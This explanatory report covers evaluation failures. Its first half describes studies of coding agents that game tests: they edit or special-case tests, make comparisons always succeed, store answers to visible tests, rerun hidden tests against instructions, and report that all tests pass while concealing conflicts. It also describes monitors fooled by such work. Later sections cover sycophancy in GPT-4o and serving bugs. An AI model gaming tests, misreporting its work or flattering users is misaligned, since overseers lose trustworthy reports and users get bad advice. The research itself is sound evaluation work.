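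The figures for the conflicting tasks are safer to rely on. The researchers confirmed that the original fix fails each altered test, but this doesn't prove that the issue rules out the altered value. SWE-bench issues often leave such details open, so an agent that takes a missing detail from the test may be doing what a sensible programmer would. A conflicting task requires the same call to return two different results, which is impossible under any reading of the issue, so a pass is hard to excuse.

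Agents passed the tests by editing them, special-casing them, making comparisons succeed regardless of the value, or writing code whose output changed from one call to the next. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 varied their methods more, using each of the four more than 14% of the time.

### Changes that reduced cheating

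Making the test files read-only stopped the edits, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still special-case the tests.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. Under loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time, whether or not the instructions mentioned passing all the tests. When told to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The effect was smaller on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under loose instructions and 54% under strict ones.

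One reason may be that the agents had no way to stop. The strict instructions told them to stop, but the agent harness required a fixed number of turns and kept returning the failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a set phrase that called for a human and ended the session. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small drop in honest performance on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

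Retries had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Newer models

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) describe a similar experiment they ran on seven newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions asked the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, some of which included criticism for earlier failures, a threat of shutdown, or a notice that a human auditor would review every change.

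| Model | Attempts that cheated | Of these, edited the test file | Of these, clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 (0%) | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 (0%) | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The two Claude models told the user about the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The other models had rarely overlooked it. Two language models that read the transcripts judged that the agent's reasoning mentioned the contradiction in 454 of the 467 attempts where it cheated. Gemini often reported that all tests passed, which was true but left out what the operator most needed to know. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and why, so the operator could at least correct it. Agents edited the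 test file in only 27 of the 467 attempts, so locking the file would have prevented little of the cheating.

The auditor notice reduced cheating in only some models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 attempts (95%) without it and 26 of 60 (43%) with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen barely changed.

Clearer instructions stopped the cheating. The original instructions were to follow the specification and pass the tests, with neither goal ranked above the other. Ozer and Nti added that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave a test failing if it contradicts the specification, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. With these additions, no model cheated in 280 attempts. The five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the matching attempts. An operator can add these three rules to an agent's standing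 instructions without knowing which test is wrong. But the tasks were tiny and had explicit specifications, and a two-line bug report may not have enough detail for an agent to notice that a test contradicts it.

A general appeal to honesty is less reliable. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) told agents "Don't cheat!" or asked them for their own work. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially but didn't end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

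They also object to impossible tests because an agent may repair an obviously broken test and say so, and an operator may be glad of it. Their benchmark instead gives agents a task that looks feasible and an opportunity to cheat. In its software tasks, the project's history contains the original fix, and an agent cheats if it goes looking for it. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did, while Claude Fable 5.1 did on 10% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 53%. Some models that never cheated on software tasks did cheat on other work. Averaged over ten kinds of work, GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate was 72%, and Claude Opus 5.5's was the lowest at 11%.

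The companies' own results also show newer models doing better. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction against such hacks lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because that evaluation tests whether models stay within permitted limits, it doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra handles a faulty test. Ozer and Nti did not include GPT-6 Astra.

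### Mistakes in tests that agents build as features

An agent can also build the wrong thing without any trick. In *Rebuild Dossier*, Fawcett (2026) had agents rebuild web applications from specifications and tests that a tool had generated from the originals. One test typed text into a page before the page was ready, so the text disappeared. Real users don't type that fast, but the agent bypassed the web framework's usual handling of input to make the test pass. In another application, a number counted upwards when the page loaded. The tool's screenshot captured it partway, at "104+", and the agent wrote "104+" into the new page as permanent text.

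These are the only two cases of this kind that Fawcett reports, and they may have a common cause, since both come from capturing a page at the wrong moment. They show that it can happen but say nothing about how often. (Fawcett later withdrew several other claims, including that the tool reliably enforced its own rules, but not these two cases.)

In both cases the agent followed the materials it was given. A stricter rule against cheating would not have helped, because the mistake was already in those materials. To catch it, someone who knew the original application would have had to look at the tests and notice that no user wants a counter frozen at 104.

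### Hidden and visible tests

Hiding the tests is the obvious defence, because an agent can't special-case an input it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Agents can learn details from visible tests that the request may omit, such as the function name `get_annotation` that the hidden tests for pylint required.

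Hidden tests can also leak. In one of Fawcett's experiments, a hidden test required exact wording that appeared nowhere in the specification. Agents were allowed to run the hidden tests once, at the end. In seven of the nine valid runs, the agent ran them five or more times and passed, because each failure message printed the required wording. In the other two, the agent followed the instruction and failed. Breaking the rule therefore led to a higher pass rate, though the test was also unfair to agents that followed it. After Fawcett added the missing text to the specification, all eight valid runs passed, although the agents still ran the hidden tests more than once.

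A team can instead show the agent some tests and withhold others, provided the written specification covers both. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points.

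In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a machine can run. An outer program had the agent write many versions and kept whichever scored best on the visible tests. One early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The version it finally kept was a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones.

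Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when used together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", which applies the term too broadly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because the agent may have made a mistake.

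Showing agents more tests had mixed results. When the visible suite for the SQL database also included tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests are better at finding broken software than at showing why it is broken. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the work was highly effective at spotting reward hacking in unambiguous cases, and that hidden tests added very little. Model monitors were less reliable in harder cases, catching only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench. One monitor accepted a patch because the agent had described complying with a faulty test as "backward compatibility".

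An operator who only needs working software can reject a patch that fails the hidden tests without knowing why it failed, but someone deciding whether to trust the agent with the next task has to read the code or the transcript to find out.

### Tests written after the patch

Hidden tests still cover only the faults that their writers thought of. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore audits 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks, using new tests written after seeing each patch. A language model compares the code with the task description, looks for requirements the patch may have missed, and writes tests for them. As in the audit by Ma and colleagues, a failed test counts only if the reference solution passes it. A second model then checks that the task description calls for the tested behaviour, without using the reference solution to judge what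 the task requires.

In one task, a program had to save compressed snapshots, and the benchmark's test checked that one file was smaller than another. One agent ensured this by cutting off the end of the first file, which made it unreadable. A test that decompresses the file and checks the contents would catch this.

The audit rejected 1,545 of the passing patches, or 34.4%. The rejected patches include honest oversights as well as tricks, so this is not a cheating rate. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid weak ones. Ma and colleagues had earlier overturned 31.5% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. Yao and colleagues discarded tests of behaviour that nobody had requested, which probably explains part of the difference. The two audits also used patches from different models.

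Auditing every patch is expensive, so on three of the benchmarks the researchers audited only a few patches per task and ran the resulting tests on the rest. This cheaper method found 72.4% of the patches that the full audit had rejected, at about 15% of the cost. SWE-ABS, which strengthens tests before seeing any patches, found only 9.9%. But the full audit agreed with just 49.2% of the cheaper method's rejections. The researchers blame this mainly on vague task descriptions. A test written for one patch may require behavior that the description doesn't specify, and so reject patches that made a different choice. Teams need to review such tests before making them permanent checks, or they will replace some false accepts with false rejects.

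### A failed test and a better result

Unexpected solutions are not always bad for the operator. Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline booking task in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, even though it got the customer a better result. Anthropic presents this as a case of a model going beyond what a fixed evaluation can measure.

According to NIST, the US standards agency, the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. If the task was meant to measure whether an agent follows the spirit of a policy, a failing grade may be correct, but it would still be a poor guide to how well the agent serves customers.

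Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. Here the airline can either close the loophole in its written policy or accept the booking and change the grader. Until it chooses, a pass or a fail means little.

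## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

A coding agent at least has tests to run, but no test file contains the right answer when somebody asks a chatbot whether to quit their job. The chatbot's developer relies instead on scores for other questions, its testers' opinions and signs that users liked the reply. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

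### Good scores and an uneasy impression

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the incident, describes four kinds of review for the combined model. Offline evaluations score its answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also cover its personality. Expert testers talk to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between paired replies and their usage with the figures for the existing model.

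The offline evaluations and the A/B test both looked good. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One of these, which employees called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

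The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI said some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees remembered a sharper warning, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a team can test for a specific fault like sycophancy much more easily than for a feeling that the model is slightly off.

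OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. It launched the update because the users in the A/B test had liked the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including replies that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version,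 which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How the thumbs signal changed the training

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, scoring each reply with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first statement, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

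An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The main signal has a weight of 1 and the thumbs signal a weight of $w$. The flattering reply gets the higher total when

$$0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w$$

which is true whenever $w$ is greater than 0.5. The main signal still favours the honest reply by the same 0.2 points, but the thumbs signal now outweighs it.

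Each change can also look harmless on its own. Suppose the thumbs signal gets a weight of only 0.4, and another training change cuts the main signal's weight from 1 to 0.75.

| Change | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal only | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Weaker main signal only | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.81 |

If an engineer tests the two changes separately, the honest reply scores higher both times. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.01, and training then makes replies like it more likely. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

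The company called this an early assessment. Its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Another change concerned ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, saying the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

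TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), an article accompanying a technology podcast, describes a 2023 study by Anthropic's researchers of how people choose between pairs of answers. People were more likely to favour an answer that matched the user's stated views, and they sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. The thumbs data may have been especially prone to this bias. Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) relays the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. In ChatGPT, the same person always does both. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since frustration gives users an obvious reason to click thumbs-down.

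### Why the A/B test could not settle the matter

The A/B test measured whether users liked the replies, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for replies that users liked. A good result therefore showed that the training had worked, but it gave little evidence of whether the replies were good for users.

Testing a model on a second group of users corrects for lucky scores, the problem described by the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. But if people in both groups tend to reward flattery, the second test repeats the error, and adding more users reduces the noise without removing the bias. OpenAI also used the A/B results to choose among the candidates, so the preference for agreeable replies could influence the outcome twice.

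Users may not notice the problem either. TWiT.tv summarises a Stanford-led study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which people talked through a personal conflict with an AI system. They rated an agreeable system about as objective as a less agreeable one, and trusted it more. After talking to the agreeable system, they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. These users would probably click thumbs-up, and the person they didn't apologise to has no way to rate the response.

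Daily return, the other result in HH's favour, has a similar weakness. People return to a tool because it is useful, but they may also return because they have come to depend on it. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use does harm, since lonely or distressed people may use it more, but it makes a rise in usage poor evidence that users are better off.

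Averages also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test that gave the new model to 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If the model made all seven much worse, the average rating would hardly change.

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people tire of, but some people don't tire of it. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, quotes a user who finds the chatbot sycophantic but enjoys the "dopamine hits". A satisfaction score would count such a user as a success after a week and probably after a year. The people who complained in April were OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody knows whether most users agreed with them. The case against the update therefore rests on the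 Model Spec and the likely effects of bad advice, as well as on complaints.

### When testers and metrics disagree

OpenAI concluded that launching was "the wrong call" and that its testers had noticed something the other reviews missed. The programmer Simon Willison agreed. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest miss was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

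There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to release the update, though. Lambert estimates that the company checks roughly a hundred or more signals before a release, and nearly all of them were positive for this one. He writes that new models often feel odd and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. He also says the update may have been a far better assistant for most tasks, failing only at personal reflection and debate.

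Blocking every model that makes testers uneasy could also stop many good releases. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 candidate models have a serious fault in their behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Blocking all 35 would stop eight bad releases and 27 good ones, so only 23% of the blocked models would be faulty. Real testers may do much better or much worse. OpenAI's account covers one launch and doesn't include how often its testers had disliked a model that turned out well.

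But a company can delay a launch to investigate a vague warning. It can ask the testers which replies bothered them and score a sample of conversations for that fault. Delaying 27 good models by a few days is worthwhile if the other eight would otherwise reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI went further in its new policy, committing to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early and comment on them.

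Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model and retreated only because of the backlash. Lambert rejects this, writing of the people who train models' behaviour that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Later reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries makes his claim hard to accept for the company as a whole, because the rate at which people returned had become an important measure there by April 2025. This doesn't show that anyone asked for flattery, since a team that selects for return visits can get a flattering model without asking for one.

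### A score for sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that work on the evaluations had already started and that it sped up after the rollback. Anthropic had built such an evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI published the first results in August 2025 in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its next major model. For the offline test, OpenAI gives a model a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response, then scores the replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also measured a random sample of the standard model's real replies in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among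 paying ones.

These are large improvements, and the second measurement is reassuring because the prompts came from real conversations. But the card's section on sycophancy doesn't explain its scale or define sycophancy. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which trains the model to avoid whatever the grader detects. Subtler flattery could survive training, and the evaluation would miss it too if its grader misses the same things.

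The comparison is also with the latest GPT-4o, and the section gives no score for the April update. Outsiders therefore can't see whether the check fails on the version people complained about, which is the first thing a programmer would want to know about a new regression test. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a flaw they share, since a model could be just as flattering as GG and show no decline against it.

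After fixing the flattery, OpenAI still had not tested for related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two evaluations, one for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for replies to people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the August version of GPT-5, which it had launched without these evaluations, and on an updated version from October.

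| Share of replies within policy | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The old version fails here and the new one passes. The August scores make the model look worse than it was in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. But they still show that a model with a much better sycophancy score could do badly on related problems.

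By 2026 OpenAI was reporting more on those neighbouring problems than on sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both cover emotional reliance, but their sections on safety, health and factual errors have no separate score for sycophancy. The newer tests run long conversations between the model and a simulated user and grade every reply, so they can catch a model that gives way gradually. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, but a model can pass that test and still praise a bad business plan.

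Both cards also include a test built from conversations in which users reported a factual error. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checks whether the new model repeats the specific error the user reported. This turns complaints directly into checks, but it would work less well for flattery, since people who enjoy a compliment rarely report it.

In August 2026 OpenAI again had to decide whether to launch a model on conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new ChatGPT model did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated conversations about self-harm, although online tests had shown no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disparity. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so a lower score does not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use. But such conversations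 are rare, so an online test can easily miss a change in how the model handles them. This time OpenAI had measured the problem, and it published the conflicting results.

### Complaints after the new checks

OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but did not remove it from ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. The model was still the company's highest-scoring for sycophancy, according to Silberling (2026) in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

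Some users found GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, cold and felt they had lost a friend. By October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and OpenAI let people choose a friendlier personality. GPT-5.2 then annoyed users by telling them things like "you're not broken" when they had never suggested they were. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 partly to fix this, and acknowledged that such faults were unlikely to show up in benchmarks. A test that measures only flattery can't detect condescension, and a condescending reply may even score better on it.

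In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found Reddit users still divided over whether the flattery had gone, with some insisting it was as bad as ever. The reporter tried five times to make ChatGPT flatter her and agree with her, and the results suggested otherwise.

An informal test by TWiT.tv's Mikah Sargent in November shows where some of the flattery may remain. GPT-6 kept answering correctly that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 51 is not prime, despite three rounds of pressure on each fact. Sargent then described a made-up quarrel in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand. GPT-6's answer put Alex in the wrong whether Sargent claimed to be Alex or Jordan. But when Sargent, as Alex, objected twice without adding any facts about the dinner, the verdict softened to "only slightly" in the wrong.

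That was a single conversation, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of people asking its model Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says it used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier labelled 9% of the conversations sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An evaluation of mostly factual questions would miss much of this sycophancy. One that covers quarrels like Alex and Jordan's needs a grader that can distinguish a fair concession from giving in, and somebody has to calibrate that grader against human judgement.

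## Claude's degraded answers of August 2025 and the search for their causes

A model's answers can get worse even when nobody has retrained it. OpenAI's flattering update changed GPT-4o itself, but every chatbot also depends on *serving software*, which sends each request to a server, runs the model's calculations there and turns the results into words. Companies keep changing this software to make it faster or cheaper. Monitoring tools raise an alarm if it crashes, but they record a success if it returns a worse answer on time and in the right format. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in such software, calls these failures "silent" and argues that they persist because nothing flags them.

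In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse. The company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, attributes the decline to three separate bugs that overlapped in time. The company added that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

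### Three bugs at once

| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | None |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September | None |
| Faulty top-k operation | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August, rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | None |

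From 5 August, the first bug sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long requests of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more there, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic has not explained why these servers gave worse answers to short requests.

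About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", so after one misrouted request, a user's follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. This concentrated the bad answers on fewer people, who got more of them. Among requests made through Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% were misrouted. Two users could therefore have different experiences and disagree about whether Claude had got worse.

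The second bug was a configuration mistake on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user might ask a question in English and find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or ask for code and get an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic discovered the extent of these problems gradually. In its first notice, it reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours because of an update to the serving software, which it had already reversed for that model. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recorded the notice because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the corruption bug. Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output until 2 September, when Anthropic identified the fault and reversed the change that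 caused it. Reversing the update for Opus 4.1 was a sensible first response, but it didn't show which other models had the same fault.

On 9 September, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) described two separate issues as resolved. Three days later, the company added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3.

### How an average can hide a defect

Suppose that Sonnet 4 normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, and that its success rate on misrouted requests falls to 40%. (Both figures are invented.) If 0.8% of requests go astray, the overall success rate is

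$$0.992 \times 80\% + 0.008 \times 40\% = 79.68\%$$

The score falls by only 0.32 points, although the affected users lose half their successes.

An evaluation could hardly detect such a small change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate $s$ on $n$ independent questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is about 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 questions. If a team tested the old and new versions on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 125,000 questions for a fall of 0.32 points to equal twice the standard error of the difference.

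Tests of coding agents have other sources of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, reports anecdotally that pass rates also change with the time of day, probably because of traffic.

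In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the hypothetical score would have fallen by 6.4 points. A 500-question evaluation might have detected that drop, but only if it was running at the time and its questions went through the same router as users' requests. A test that sent its questions directly to a correctly configured server would have shown a score of 80% throughout. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly, but not yet continuously on its production systems. Dilution may therefore be only part of the reason the scores didn't reveal this bug.

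Another reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a syntax error, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The agent then passes a test that grades only the finished program, but a person watching it sees careless mistakes and has to wait longer.

### The missing top token

Eight months earlier, Anthropic's engineers had seen a symptom similar to the third bug's and thought they had found its cause.

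A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Here is an invented list for the word after "The cat sat on the":

| Token | mat | floor | sofa | roof | moon | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 2% | 1% |

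To avoid nonsense, the software first removes the least likely tokens. It keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a threshold, which for Claude is typically 99% or 99.9%. With a threshold of 99%, it keeps the first five words and removes "spoon". A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token, "mat".

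In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. In an ordinary sentence, that might mean writing "floor" instead of "mat", which does little harm. But if the next token in a program should be a closing bracket, with a probability of 98%, dropping it leaves only the tokens that share the other 2%, and most of them would probably break the program. The engineers added a workaround for temperature zero.

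By August 2025 Anthropic had traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's models calculate probabilities in a 16-bit format that rounds numbers coarsely. For example, the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, shows 1.00390625 becoming exactly 1.0 in this format. But the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, can convert some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. Two steps may then use slightly different values for the same probability.

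A simplified case shows how this can remove the top token. Suppose the probability of "mat" is 50.1% in the precise format and 50.0% in the coarse one. One step finds the highest probability, 50.1%. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it uses the coarse values, so it discards "mat".

The engineers had reproduced this mismatch with a small program, and in late August they released new code that fixed it. They also removed the December workaround because they believed they had dealt with the root cause.

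Removing the workaround exposed another bug, in an operation called *approximate top-k*. This operation is meant to find the most probable tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary, which is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga and Yerram, 2025) describes the standard method, which divides the list into equal groups, keeps the best entry from each group and sorts only those. If "mat" and "floor" are the two most probable tokens and land in the same group, "floor" is dropped.

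Such losses are rare when there are many groups. Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, the Google paper that introduced the method, calculate that for the top $K$ entries and $L$ groups, the average share that survives is at least

$$\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{K-1}$$

With 1,000 groups, the approximation keeps at least 99.1% of the top ten tokens on average. It should always keep the most probable token, because that token is the best entry in whichever group it lands, so losing it is a malfunction rather than an expected error of the approximation.

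Anthropic traced the malfunction to the compiler. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor but sometimes gave completely wrong ones on TPUs. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Bjarke Roune, who led the software for an earlier generation of TPUs, considers such intermittent errors the worst bugs in AI software because they can escape testing and then do damage unnoticed for a long time. He says the operation was new and evidently needed more testing, although Google's researchers had published the method three years earlier.

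The December workaround had been masking this bug as well. While it was in place, a test for the missing token at temperature zero could pass whether the underlying software had two faults, one or none. The engineers' small program was a better test because it isolated the precision mismatch, but passing it after the repair showed only that the mismatch was gone. Before removing the workaround, they needed to know whether the software would keep the most probable token without it at every batch size the servers used. Anthropic has not said whether it checked this. The bug appeared unpredictably, so a brief check could have missed it.

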